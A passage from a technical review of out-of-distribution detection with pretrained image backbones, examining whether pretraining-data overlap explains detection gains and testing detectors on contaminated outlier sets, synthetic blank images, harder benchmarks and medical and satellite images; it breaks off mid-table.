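All these classifiers were fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K, so they don't contradict the finding for frozen DINOv3, but they do show that neither size nor accuracy makes the scores interchangeable. Frozen DINOv2 is also sensitive to the choice of score, with an eight-point gap between MD and RMD. Barkley and colleagues' result may be specific to DINOv3 or to the two detectors they compared.

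Mahalanobis++ is the safest default of the three scores in the table, since it is the best or close to the best for every model. The choice of score still affects which backbone looks best. Among the largest models in the table, the augreg ViT has the best result under plain MD, at 24.2%, while ConvNeXt V2 has the best result under Mahalanobis++, at 18.4%.

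## Tests of overlap between pretraining data and outliers

A backbone may separate outliers from familiar images because its features work well for all kinds of images, or because it saw those same outliers during pretraining. The feature space can look similar in both cases, so measuring its geometry doesn't show which explanation is correct. Researchers have to find out what the pretraining data contained and, ideally, change it.

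### Images, classes and visual domain

Pretraining data can share exact images, classes, or only a general look with a test. NINCO has outliers of each kind. Its bagpipe photographs come from ImageNet-21k, so a backbone pretrained on that whole collection has probably trained on the same files. Its staplers come from a different dataset, but ImageNet-21k also has a stapler class. Its fireworks match no ImageNet-21k class but are ordinary web photographs, like most of that collection.

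Deleting duplicate files would remove the bagpipe images but not the stapler images. Ordinary photographs also share a general look, and a test can avoid that similarity only by using a different kind of image, such as medical scans.

Pretraining data can also overlap with the familiar classes, as ImageNet-21k does with ImageNet-1K. A backbone that learned those classes in pretraining may group them more tightly, which could make all outliers easier to detect, even those unlike anything in the pretraining data. This overlap is not a leak, because the user supplies labeled examples of the familiar classes anyway. But the benefit may not extend to users whose classes are missing from ImageNet-21k.

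### What the pretraining collections contain

ImageNet-O, like SSB-hard, is a subset of ImageNet-21k. It contains 2,000 images from outside the ImageNet-1K classes that a ResNet-50 confidently assigned to one of 200 familiar classes. Pretraining on all of ImageNet-21k therefore includes both the outlier classes and the test images themselves, unless the backbone's developers held those images out.

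CIFAR comes from a separate collection of tiny images, but many of its classes also occur in ImageNet. Bitterwolf and colleagues cite a 2022 suggestion that this overlap may partly explain why models pretrained on ImageNet-21k detect CIFAR-100 images so well when CIFAR-10 is the familiar set. Even the smaller ImageNet-1K has classes related to those in CIFAR-10. Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) list 153 of them in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, many of them dog breeds. Therefore, in the test on which Fort and colleagues reached 96%, the pretraining data contained counterparts of both the familiar classes and the outliers.

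| Outlier set | Source of the images | Overlap with ImageNet-21k |
|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | ImageNet-21k | All classes, and the images unless held out |
| ImageNet-O | ImageNet-21k | All classes, and the images unless held out |
| NINCO | Mostly iNaturalist and smaller datasets | 55 of 64 classes, and the images of one |
| CIFAR-100 | Separate collection | Many classes |
| CIFAR-10 | Separate collection | 153 related classes in ImageNet-1K alone |

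Class names are a poor guide to overlap. More than half of NINCO's classes come from Species, a collection of 1,316 species that its makers selected because they were not in ImageNet-21k. ImageNet-21k has no classes for the California two-spot octopus or the dreamfish, but it has broader classes for octopuses and sea bream. A filter that compares only exact names would miss most of this overlap.

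The largest pretraining datasets, those used for CLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3, have no class lists to compare with the outlier classes. Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Pre-Trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?*, assume that CLIP's training data resembles most natural photographs. This is reasonable, but it leaves no group of ordinary photographs absent from CLIP's data to use for comparison. Tests that compare overlapping with non-overlapping classes therefore use backbones pretrained on ImageNet, and their results may not apply to DINOv3.

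### Outliers with and without a counterpart in ImageNet-21k

If overlap explained the gains, pretraining on ImageNet-21k should help most with outliers whose class occurs in that dataset. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested this in an appendix. They applied a ViT that classifies images into the ImageNet-21k classes to the images in each of NINCO's 64 classes, and checked whether any of its eight most common predictions matched the NINCO class. They found a match for 55 classes and none for the other nine, which include cupcakes, fireworks, high heels and a thumb piano. They computed the average error (FPR95) on each group for all 26 classifiers in their survey.

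They write that most models and scores did better on the overlapping classes. In their tables, 25 of the 26 classifiers had a lower error on those classes with MSP, but only three did with MD. Classifiers without outside pretraining show much the same differences, so the overlapping and non-overlapping classes probably differ in difficulty for reasons unrelated to ImageNet-21k.

The fairer comparison is how much pretraining reduces the error within each group. The survey has seven pairs of classifiers that share an architecture and image size, one trained only on ImageNet-1K and the other pretrained on ImageNet-21k. Averaging over the seven pairs gives these reductions, in percentage points:

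| Score | Classes in ImageNet-21k (55) | Classes not in ImageNet-21k (9) |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 13.9 | 7.1 |
| kNN | 14.1 | 17.0 |
| MD | 13.5 | 21.2 |
| RMD | 13.3 | 13.9 |

With the three distance scores, pretraining helped at least as much on classes that ImageNet-21k lacks as on classes it contains. For MD, the gain was larger on the non-overlapping classes in six of the seven pairs, which is the opposite of what the overlap explanation predicts. The MSP results fit the prediction, since the gain was larger on overlapping classes in all seven pairs and about twice as large on average.

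The ViT is the exception under MD, which matters because it is the best detector in the survey. Pretraining reduced its error by 33.8 points on overlapping classes and by 24.9 points on the others. Overlap might account for the difference of about nine points, but most of the improvement also appears on classes without a match.

Bitterwolf and colleagues saw no substantial difference between the groups in the effect of pretraining, but they warn that the results need care because the groups differ in size and difficulty. Their caution is justified, because with nine classes a single one can move the average by up to 11 points, and the error varies widely between classes. For the pretrained ViT with MD, it was 11% on fireworks and 80% on high heels. The sorting method could also have missed a matching class that the ViT rarely predicted. "No overlap" means only that no class matched closely.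 Cupcakes, for example, are similar to other cakes that ImageNet-21k may well include.

A detector can miss an outlier class even when its backbone was pretrained on that class. ImageNet-21k has a fur seal class, and a ViT that classifies into the ImageNet-21k classes labeled 92% of NINCO's Galápagos fur seals correctly and mistook only 6% for sea lions. After fine-tuning on ImageNet-1K, which has a sea lion class but no fur seal class, the ViT with MD accepted 98% of the same photographs as familiar. Either fine-tuning removed the distinction or MD gave it too little weight. Doughnuts also have their own class in ImageNet-21k, but the detector accepted 84% of them, and the network often classified them as bagels.

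### Outliers taken from the pretraining classes

Miyai and colleagues deliberately chose outliers that resemble the pretraining data. All their main backbones were pretrained on ImageNet-1K, some with labels and some with self-supervised methods. They froze each backbone and trained a linear layer on CIFAR-100 or another familiar set. The outliers came from two selections of ImageNet-1K classes, ImageNet-30 and the 20-class ImageNet-20-O. Both consist of test and validation images, so they share classes and a domain with the pretraining data but not the images themselves. The researchers removed any outlier class that also occurred in the familiar set.

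The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-100 and the AUROC of MSP on two sets of outliers.

| Backbone and pretraining | Accuracy | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, labels | 73.8% | 73.9% | 80.0% |
| ResNet-50, BYOL | 76.5% | 72.9% | 72.5% |
| ResNet-50, SwAV | 76.3% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| ResNet-50, MoCo v2 | 71.9% | 69.2% | 49.2% |
| ViT-S, labels | 75.7% | 75.7% | 89.5% |
| ViT-S, iBOT | 78.5% | 74.4% | 55.5% |
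| ViT-S, DINO | 76.5% | 73.3% | 56.6% |

BYOL, SwAV, MoCo v2, iBOT and DINO all learn without labels. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, they detect CIFAR-10 outliers nearly as well as supervised pretraining does, and four of the five classify the familiar images more accurately. They fall far behind when the outliers come from ImageNet-30, and MoCo v2 does no better than chance. MSP failed to separate these outliers from CIFAR-100 even though the backbones had trained on more than a million images from the same collection as the outliers.

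Other scores that rely on the classifier's outputs did not solve the problem. With energy, MoCo v2's AUROC on the same pair fell to 34.9%, so the outliers usually scored as more familiar than the CIFAR-100 images. Replacing the linear layer with a three-layer network left the AUROC at 49.1%. CLIP had the same weakness. With a linear layer trained on CIFAR-100, a CLIP ViT-B/16 reached 68.0% on ImageNet-30, compared with 93.4% for a supervised network of the same size.

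Miyai and colleagues explain the difference by how each kind of pretraining arranges the outliers. Supervised pretraining pulls images of one class together, so the outliers form compact groups away from the familiar classes. Self-supervised pretraining has no objective that does this, so it leaves the outliers scattered, and some land where the linear classifier is confident. The paper illustrates this explanation with a drawing but does not measure it directly.

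On ImageNet-30 against CIFAR-100, the kNN score on the same frozen features had an AUROC of at least 99.95% for all seven backbones, so "scattered" can't mean that the outliers lie among the familiar images. A linear classifier can be confident about a point that is far from all its training data. Suppose a classifier has two outputs, $a$ and $-a$, where $a$ is the first coordinate of the feature vector. Its confidence is 99.8% at both (3, 0) and (3, 100), because the second coordinate has no effect. If all familiar images lie near the first axis, a distance score easily detects the second point.

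### Does image resolution make the kNN test too easy?

A detector could get a perfect score on this test by using sharpness alone, without distinguishing classes. CIFAR images are blurry once enlarged to the 224 pixels that the backbones expect, while ImageNet-30 images are sharp. Barkley and colleagues avoid this problem in their tests on small-image datasets by shrinking all images to the lowest resolution in the comparison and then enlarging them. Miyai and colleagues report no such test for ImageNet-30, but their other results allow a partial check. The table gives the range of AUROC over the four ResNet-50 backbones.

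| Familiar set / outliers | Resolution | MSP | kNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / ImageNet-30 | Low / normal | 69.4–95.8% | 99.99–100% |
| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | Low / low | 84.8–88.3% | 77.0–83.8% |
| Food-101 / ImageNet-30 | Normal / normal | 68.7–93.6% | 99.8–99.9% |
| Caltech-101 / ImageNet-20-O | Normal / normal | 85.4–97.5% | 96.2–97.9% |

When both sets are blurry, kNN drops to around 80% and does worse than MSP on every backbone. The sharpness of the outliers is one likely reason for the perfect scores, though CIFAR-100 is also closer in meaning to CIFAR-10 than ImageNet-30 is.

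Caltech-101 gives the most useful comparison because its images, like ImageNet's, are ordinary photographs of objects at a normal resolution. kNN still beats MSP on four backbones, by 0.4 points for supervised pretraining, 2.6 for BYOL, 4.1 for SwAV and 11 for MoCo v2, and ties with it on the supervised ViT. Resolution therefore seems to have exaggerated kNN's advantage but not created it. Food-101 is less informative, since photographs of dishes differ so plainly from those of ImageNet objects that a high score is unsurprising.

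Resolution also confounds the MSP comparison of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-30 as outliers, because ImageNet-30 both overlaps with the pretraining data and has sharper images. Miyai and colleagues ran another comparison that comes closer to isolating class overlap. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set, they used plant photographs from iNaturalist and scenes from SUN as outliers. Both sets look like ImageNet photographs, but their makers tried to exclude the ImageNet-1K classes. The table gives the AUROC of MSP with a ResNet-50.

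| Pretraining | ImageNet-30 | iNaturalist | SUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 95.8% | 87.3% | 89.9% |
| BYOL | 86.0% | 83.6% | 88.4% |
| SwAV | 81.1% | 87.5% | 88.7% |
| MoCo v2 | 69.4% | 73.8% | 78.7% |

The supervised network detected outlier classes from its pretraining six to eight points better than the other photographs. SwAV and MoCo v2 did worse on classes from their pretraining, and BYOL's results were mixed. The three sets differ in subject as well as in overlap, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But the supervised result agrees with the NINCO split, in which overlap also seemed to help MSP. Overlap apparently helps a confidence score only when the backbone has learned the outlier classes from labels.

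The experiments can't measure the effect of overlap on kNN. Its score of 100% on classes from pretraining rules out a comparison, and the paper gives no kNN results for iNaturalist or SUN.

Fine-tuning the whole backbone nearly erased the differences between pretraining methods. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set, it raised MoCo v2's MSP result on ImageNet-30 from 69.4% to 93.0% and DINO's from 80.0% to 99.1%. Miyai and colleagues attribute this to forgetting. If they are right, forgetting improved detection here, although several researchers blamed it for worse detection on ImageNet-1K.

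Nobody can know in advance whether an outlier will resemble the pretraining data, so Miyai and colleagues also looked for a score that works either way. They averaged results over the four ResNet-50 backbones, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar set and both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-30 as outliers. MSP averaged 84.6%, kNN 90.3% and ViM 95.1%. ViM combines the classifier's outputs with the part of the feature vector outside the main directions of the familiar data.

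### Removing classes before pretraining

The most direct test of overlap is to delete classes related to the outliers from the pretraining data and retrain the backbone. Hendrycks and colleagues instead deleted classes related to the familiar set, so their experiments test whether pretraining helps only because the network has already learned from classes like the familiar ones.

They pretrained Wide ResNets, a type of convolutional network, on a version of ImageNet-1K shrunk to CIFAR's resolution, then fine-tuned them. In a side experiment they left out the 153 classes related to CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 as before. The deletion changed little:

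| Test on CIFAR-10 | Effect of deleting the 153 classes | Benefit of pretraining, for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under adversarial attack | Lower by 1.0 point | About 11.6 points |
| Average error with corrupted training labels | 14.5% instead of 15.9% | 28.7% without pretraining |
| Error with unbalanced classes | Higher by 2.1 points | 12.6 points better than SMOTE, a rebalancing method |

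The network pretrained without the related classes did slightly better with corrupted labels than the one pretrained with them. Most of the benefit in these tests evidently came from training on natural images in general. However, none of the three tests measures outlier detection.

Hendrycks and colleagues removed classes from the pretraining data in only one of their outlier detection tests. The familiar set was Tiny ImageNet, which consists of 200 ImageNet classes, and they left all 200 out of pretraining. They scored images by MSP and averaged the results over several outlier sets, including random noise, textures and scenes.

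| Familiar set | Related classes deleted from pretraining | AUROC, no pretraining | AUROC, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | No | 91.5% | 94.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | No | 69.4% | 83.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Yes, all 200 | 71.8% | 73.9% |

The gain was smallest on Tiny ImageNet, where the familiar classes had been deleted from the pretraining data. The datasets differ in too many ways to conclude from this that overlap with the familiar classes produced most of the 14-point gain on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-10 gain was almost as small as the Tiny ImageNet gain, even though CIFAR-10's related classes stayed in the pretraining data. A proper comparison would require pretraining twice for the same familiar set, once with the related classes and once without.

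None of the outlier sets contained images from the pretraining data, so exact duplicates can't explain the gains, though scenes and textures could still overlap with ImageNet in content. Miyai and colleagues add that the study covers only supervised pretraining, small datasets and full fine-tuning, so its finding that pretraining helps may not hold for frozen or self-supervised backbones.

Much of the material for the missing experiment already exists. A researcher could pretrain one network on all of ImageNet-1K and another without the 153 classes related to CIFAR-10, then use CIFAR-100 as the familiar set and CIFAR-10 as the outliers. A third network, trained without 153 unrelated classes, would control for the smaller amount of data. If MD or kNN detected CIFAR-10 images equally well with all three networks, class overlap could not explain much of the gain. If only the network without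 the related classes did worse, overlap would be the natural explanation. The researcher would need to choose the classes carefully, because several of the 153 are also close to CIFAR-100 classes, and removing them would weaken the network's features for the familiar images too. Repeating the experiment with ImageNet-21k would take far more compute but would test the backbones that gave the largest gains.

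### The same dispute in one-class detection

In one-class anomaly detection, a single class is familiar and everything else is an outlier. Around 2020, most leading methods learned their features only from images of the familiar class. Reiss, Cohen and colleagues (2020), in *PANDA*, argued that this restriction needlessly limited them. According to the paper, others had avoided outside data because they feared that features from another domain would not transfer, and because they were curious how well a detector could do without it. Three of the paper's four authors later wrote *No Free Lunch*.

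Their simplest detector takes a large ResNet pretrained on ImageNet, leaves it frozen, and scores each image by its average distance to the nearest familiar images. They report that this outperformed much more complicated methods, even on images quite unlike ImageNet's. They then adapted the features to the familiar class by pulling its images toward a fixed center $c$, usually the average of the original feature vectors:

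$$L_{\text{compact}}=\sum_x\lVert f(x)-c\rVert^2 .$$

The difficulty is that a network can bring this loss to zero by giving every possible image the same feature vector $c$, which makes detection impossible. Even well before that point, the features may lose distinctions that pretraining had created. The simplest remedy is to stop early, after 15 passes through the data on CIFAR-10. Another is to penalize changes to the weights that mattered most in pretraining:

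$$L=L_{\text{compact}}+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i(\theta_i-\theta_i^{*})^2 .$$

In this formula, $\theta_i^{*}$ is a weight's value after pretraining and $\theta_i$ is its current value. $F_i$ is the average squared gradient of the pretraining loss with respect to that weight, so a weight with a large $F_i$ can move only a little. Both remedies work by preserving what the features gained from pretraining, so the detector depends on it.

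PANDA reached an AUROC of 96.2% on one-class CIFAR-10, while the best earlier method in the paper's comparison reached 90.1%. Reiss and colleagues conclude that pretrained features are preferable for most practical purposes. This is reasonable engineering advice, since a user who can download a better backbone has little reason not to use it.

The result is weaker evidence about novelty. The familiar class and the outliers in this test all come from CIFAR-10, which has those 153 related classes in ImageNet-1K, so the pretrained network had already learned from labels to separate many of the things the detector must separate. CSI averaged 94.3% on the same benchmark with a small network and no outside data. Outside data and a larger network together added only about two points, far less than the 18-point gap on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10.

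PANDA's results on MVTec, a set of photographs of manufactured objects with defects, are less open to the objection that the pretraining data overlap with the outliers. The task is to find the damaged pixels, and scratches and dents are not object classes that the network could have learned from ImageNet labels. Frozen ImageNet features with a nearest-neighbor score reached 96.0%, compared with 89.0% for earlier work.

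Reiss and colleagues also tested outlier exposure, in which the detector trains on outside images treated as outliers. This raised the CIFAR-10 result to 98.9%. Outlier exposure and pretraining overlap both involve training on images that resemble the outliers, but only outlier exposure trains the network to treat them as unfamiliar. In ordinary pretraining, a bus is one class among many, and whether it later counts as familiar depends on the user's list of familiar classes.

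### Familiar objects in outlier sets

Many images in the standard outlier sets contain an object from the familiar classes, which can also distort these comparisons because correctly accepting such an image counts as an error. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each of the common outlier sets for ImageNet-1K, ignoring unclear cases. The table gives the share that showed a familiar object.

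| Outlier set | Images with a familiar object |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist (plants) | 2.5% |

Some of these images belong to a class that is familiar under another name. For example, Places has hayfields, and ImageNet-1K has a class for hay. In other images, the familiar object appears incidentally, such as a plate beside a table knife or a zebra in the "striped" category of Textures. The first problem is especially common in ImageNet-21k because it mixes broad and narrow classes. Its "police dog" class is not listed under any breed, but most of the photographs show German shepherds, which are an ImageNet-1K class.

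Such errors penalize better models more. One outlier image shows a flying fox in front of some oranges, and orange is a familiar class. A ViT recognized the oranges so confidently that the detector accepted the image, which counted as a mistake. A weaker ResNet-50 misclassified the flying fox as a squirrel monkey, but with such low confidence that the detector rejected the image, which counted as a success.

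The appendix to the same paper shows that familiar objects in the outlier images can hide much of the difference between two models. With MSP, a ResNet-50 had an FPR95 of 79.5% on the Species sample and the more accurate EfficientNetV2-M had 72.0%, a difference of 7.5 points. Removing the images with familiar objects lowered the figures to 69.2% and 52.9% and increased the difference to 16.3 points. For one strong detector, over 85% of the apparent mistakes on Species were images that contained a familiar object.

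Because of the errors, even a detector that rejects every true outlier would have a high FPR95. If it accepted 95% of the images with familiar objects, as it does other familiar images, its measured FPR95 would be about 57% on Places ($0.95\times 59.5\%$) and 40% on SSB-hard. Frozen DINOv2 with kNN had a lower FPR95 on Places, 42.8%. If the inspected sample is representative, DINOv2 must have rejected more than a quarter of the Places images that contain familiar objects, and the benchmark counted those rejections as correct.

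Pretraining overlap may make a pretrained model look better at novelty detection than it is, while contamination may hide part of a real improvement. SSB-hard has both problems, so a gain or loss on that set is weak evidence for or against the overlap explanation.

The manual checking used to remove familiar objects from NINCO may have slightly biased results in favor of ViTs. To help the checkers remember 1,000 classes, the researchers displayed a ViT's five most likely classes beside each picture. This made familiar objects that the ViT recognized easier to notice and remove than those that only another network would have recognized.

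## Tests on harder benchmarks, simple synthetic images and specialist domains

The overlap tests mostly used ordinary photographs of objects, animals and scenes. A hospital or a satellite operator needs a detector for images that web collections rarely include, and any camera's lens can get covered. Good averages on standard benchmarks are weak evidence of how a detector will perform in such cases, and they can hide classes on which it fails almost completely.

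### Where the best NINCO detector fails

The best detector in the survey by Bitterwolf and colleagues, the pretrained ViT-B with MD, wrongly accepts 27.5% of NINCO's outliers on average, but the rate varies widely between classes. The table lists some of the worst results, with the familiar class that the outliers are mistaken for.

| Outlier class | Accepted as familiar | Confused with |
|---|---|---|
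| Galápagos fur seal | 98% | Sea lion |
| Cat-faced spider | 91% | Barn spider |
| Doughnut | 84% | Bagel |
| Chicken quesadilla | 73% | Burrito |
| Spaghetti bolognese | 69% | Carbonara |

The threshold accepts 95% of familiar photographs, so the detector rejects fur seals even less often than it rejects real ImageNet-1K images.

All five outliers have a close relative or a lookalike among the familiar classes. MD accepts an image if it is close to a single class, however far it is from the other 999. Bitterwolf and colleagues concede that people would also find the seal and the spider hard, but the doughnut should be obvious. The difficulty isn't specific to one architecture, since a pretrained ConvNeXt rarely did better on the classes that the ViT detected poorly. It also missed some that the ViT detected, such as the long-tailed silverfish.

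Scores that use the feature vector help on hard classes as well as easy ones. MD, RMD and ViM improved on MSP for both when tested with the same ViT, while the largest classifier output improved on it mainly for easy classes. Mahalanobis++ has since lowered FPR95 by an average of 7 points relative to ViM, the previous best score, across the 44 models that Müller and Hein tested. However, the average can improve this much while lookalike classes remain difficult.

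### Plain black images and other simple tests

Bitterwolf and colleagues also built 17 sets of simple synthetic images that any good detector should reject. Each set has 400 images, and a detector fails a set if it accepts more than 10% of them. The table shows the percentage accepted on four of the sets.

| Backbone and pretraining | Score | Black | White | Gray | Single colors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
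| ViT, ImageNet-21k | MD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ViT, ImageNet-21k | ViM | 0 | 100 | 46 | 0.5 |
| ConvNeXt, ImageNet-1K only | MD | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| ConvNeXt, ImageNet-21k | MD | 100 | 100 | 100 | 2.8 |
| ConvNeXt, ImageNet-21k | MSP | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ConvNeXt, ImageNet-21k | Cosine | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With MD, the pretrained ConvNeXt accepts all 400 plain black images, while the pretrained ViT rejects them all. The images are identical once resized, so this amounts to a single test, but it matters because a broken or covered camera produces such images. ImageNet-21k pretraining fixed the ConvNeXt's problem with colored images but not with black, white and gray ones.

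The scores that do best on natural outliers are often the worst on the synthetic tests. MD, RMD and ViM each failed several of these tests on at least 21 of the 26 classifiers. They were reliable only on the ViTs pretrained on ImageNet-21k, the BiT models and a pretrained EfficientNetV2. The cosine score, which compares only the directions of feature vectors, failed several tests on only seven classifiers.

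Vector length may explain some of these failures, because a blank image may well produce a short feature vector like those MD wrongly accepted on Swin V2. Bitterwolf and colleagues did not test this. A separate check for blank images would take little work, and MSP already catches the ones in the table.

A more serious weakness is that deliberate, barely visible changes to images can reduce even very large CLIP models to near-chance performance, as Adaloglou and colleagues found.

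### Harder tests for large pretrained models

By 2022 the fine-tuned ViTs had come close to the ceiling on the CIFAR pairs. Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, responded by generating near-OOD images artificially. They trained an image generator to produce pictures that look like the familiar images but make a group of $T$ classifiers disagree. If $p_t$ is the class distribution from classifier $t$ and $H$ is entropy, the disagreement on an image $x$ is

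$$I(x)=H\Big[\frac1T\sum_{t}p_t(y\mid x)\Big]-\frac1T\sum_{t}H\big[p_t(y\mid x)\big].$$

Suppose one classifier assigns an image a 100% probability of being a cat and another assigns it a 100% probability of being a dog. Their average prediction is 50% for each class, which has an entropy of 0.69, while each individual prediction has an entropy of zero, so $I=0.69$. If both classifiers instead assign 50% to each class, the average and individual predictions all have an entropy of 0.69, so $I=0$.

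Pretrained ViTs did consistently worse on the generated images than on the standard benchmarks, although models that did well on one kind of test tended to do well on the other. The weakness of the approach is that it relies on classifiers rather than people to identify outliers, so a generated image could still show a familiar object or nothing recognizable.

Cappio Borlino, Lu and Tommasi (2024), of the Politecnico di Torino, used real photographs instead. In *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning*, they argue that taking outliers from a different dataset often makes the task too easy for large pretrained models. In their benchmark, OODDB, the familiar and unfamiliar test images always come from the same dataset. They split each dataset's classes in half at random, treat one half as familiar, and repeat the split three times. The five datasets cover textures, aerial photographs, scenes, car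 models and everyday objects. The everyday objects appear in six visual styles and belong to the 100 classes least related to those in ImageNet-1K.

The second part of the benchmark changes the style as well. The detector's familiar examples might be photographs and paintings, while all the test images are clip art. The detector should accept a familiar object in the new style and reject an unfamiliar one.

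The table gives average AUROC for nearest-neighbor scores. In the last column, the familiar examples come from five styles and the test images from the sixth.

| Backbone | Same dataset and style | New style |
|---|---|---|
| DINO ViT-B, frozen | 73.0% | 61.6% |
| DINOv2 ViT-L, frozen | 79.8% | 71.3% |
| DINOv2 ViT-L, fine-tuned | 88.6% | 74.8% |
| DINOv2 ViT-L, average of frozen and fine-tuned weights | 89.1% | 78.6% |

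DINOv2 was the best frozen backbone when the style stayed the same, so large-scale pretraining still helps on these harder tests. But it accepted 66.7% of unfamiliar images as familiar (its FPR95). On the usual far-OOD sets for ImageNet-1K, it accepted 31.6% when images were scored by their distance to the class means.

More pretraining data did not always help. A ViT-L with supervised pretraining on ImageNet-21k scored 70.7%, less than the smaller DINO model, which was pretrained only on ImageNet-1K. BiT, also pretrained on ImageNet-21k, scored 76.7%. Frozen features from ImageNet-1K scored only 53.3% with SimCLR and 64.3% with CSI, so these contrastive methods, which had worked well when trained on the familiar classes, transferred poorly to new ones.

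Fine-tuning gained nine points when the style stayed the same but did worse on the standard far-OOD sets, where frozen DINOv2 reached an AUROC of 92.5% and the best fine-tuned version reached 90.4%. This fits the explanation that fine-tuning causes forgetting. With a new style, fine-tuning improved AUROC but worsened FPR95, which rose from 80.8% to 83.2%. Averaging the pretrained and fine-tuned weights recovered some of the loss from fine-tuning, but made the smaller ImageNet-1K models considerably worse.

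When the image style changed, CLIP got the best result, 81.7%, by comparing images with the names of the familiar classes. Names have no visual style, so the change affects only the test image. This method worked less well on textures, aerial photographs and car models, whose labels CLIP handles poorly. Using nearest neighbors among CLIP's image features worked much better than using class names when the style stayed the same, but worse when it changed.

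### Medical images

Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2026), in *MaRS*, tested frozen general-purpose backbones on three kinds of medical image. Their method trains a small autoencoder to compress the feature vectors of familiar images to 128 numbers and rebuild them. If $\hat z$ is the rebuilt version of $z$, the residual is $r=z-\hat z$, and the score is a Mahalanobis distance on the residual:

$$s_{\mathrm{MaRS}}(x)=r^\top\Sigma_r^{-1}r,$$

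where $\Sigma_r$ is the covariance of the residuals of familiar images. Unlike MD, it needs no class labels.

The table shows AUROC with a small supervised ViT. The tissue images are crops of cells from tumor slides in the MIDOG collection. In the skin test, the outliers show lesions that arise from pigment cells, and the familiar images show other lesions.

| Score | Tissue, new scanner | Tissue, near-OOD | X-rays of children instead of adults | Unfamiliar skin lesions |
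|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 46.7% | 48.9% | 71.6% | 49.0% |
| kNN | 90.9% | 80.1% | 90.6% | 57.4% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 92.6% | 83.8% | 93.1% | 57.2% |
| MaRS | 93.4% | 83.4% | 94.0% | 59.2% |

The distance scores do far better than MSP on tissue and X-rays. MaRS leads Mahalanobis++ by only 0.7 points on average across these four tests and a far-OOD one. Di Salvo and colleagues call the difference statistically significant, but they counted three MaRS runs on each test as separate comparisons with the same Mahalanobis++ result, which overstates the evidence.

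On skin lesions every score is close to chance. This is the table's clearest test of new classes within one kind of image, although the detector had only 1,535 familiar images to learn from. A cell imaged with a new scanner isn't an outlier in the sense used for ImageNet, because it is still the same kind of cell. Di Salvo and colleagues want to detect changes like this because they can make a diagnosis unreliable without anyone noticing, but a user looking for new diseases would consider these detections false alarms.

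The scanner result also makes the near-OOD result harder to interpret. The near-OOD images come from other types of cancer and other species, and often from other equipment too. A change of scanner alone was easier to detect than these images, so the detector may have flagged some of them because of differences in scanning. The survey *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) describes the same pattern in earlier work, where MD tended to do well on changes of context and badly on new classes.

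Larger backbones did not reliably help here either. Mahalanobis++ generally got worse when Di Salvo and colleagues replaced small backbones with base-sized ones, both for supervised ViTs and for DINOv3. They suspect that a covariance matrix is hard to estimate for vectors twice as long, which is plausible for the small skin lesion dataset. On ordinary photographs, however, Barkley and colleagues had found steady gains with size for DINOv3.

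CLIP models can be used to check whether a backbone needs to know the familiar classes already. In *ReMaD*, Bolluyt and Comaniciu (2026) tested three base-sized CLIP models on MIDOG, with three familiar classes: dividing cells, cells that resemble them, and background tissue. When the models classified images by comparing them with the class names, they were right 22 to 32% of the time, below the 33% expected from random guessing. Yet plain MD on the same frozen features detected near-OOD tissue with an AUROC of 81 to 88%, and far-OOD cell images with an AUROC above 99%.

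All three models also did better on near-OOD tissue than on near-OOD photographs with ImageNet-1K as the familiar set, where MD reached 64 to 74%. If the gains came mainly from overlap with the pretraining data, one would expect better results on the photographs, because web collections contain many more animals than tumor slides. The comparison is loose, since ImageNet-1K has 1,000 classes instead of three and no change of scanner helps reveal its outliers. But it shows that a backbone can produce useful distances for classes it cannot identify by name.

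Bolluyt and Comaniciu's own method drops the directions with the least variance before computing MD. This added at most one point on near-OOD tissue, but five to eight points on far-OOD photographs for ImageNet-1K. MaRS does nearly the reverse, giving extra weight to low-variance directions of the residual. This is another sign that the most useful directions depend on the data and the backbone.

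### Specialist backbones for tissue slides

Other groups start from a backbone trained on medical images. Kahya, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images*, used TITAN, a model trained on tissue slides and text, and treated two common types of lung cancer as the familiar classes. They trained a small classifier on TITAN's frozen feature vectors and applied standard scores to it. On five sets of cancers from other organs, MD reached an AUROC of 91 to 95%, while MSP reached 77 to 81%.

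Unfamiliar conditions within the lung were harder to detect. MD reached 80% on rare lung cancers and 72 to 74% on two groups of non-cancerous conditions. Kahya and colleagues' own method, ZIO, compares a slide with a blend of each class's text description and one example slide. It reached 87% on the rare cancers and about 97% on the non-cancerous conditions. ZIO uses TITAN's features directly, without the extra classifier, which may have discarded information that MD needed. The non-cancerous slides also come from a different collection than the familiar ones, so differences in preparation could have made them easier to detect.

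### Satellite images and other narrow domains

*Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the group behind *Beyond the Class Subspace*, included satellite photographs of land use in its tests. As in the later paper, held-back classes served as near-OOD inputs. The far-OOD inputs were digits, textures, scenes, ordinary objects and chest X-rays. It compared a small, frozen DINOv2 pretrained on general images with an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 fine-tuned on the familiar classes.

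The table gives FPR95 under the reverse convention (the share of familiar images wrongly flagged).

| Detector | Satellite, held-back classes | Satellite, other domains | Colon tissue, held-back classes | Colon tissue, other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
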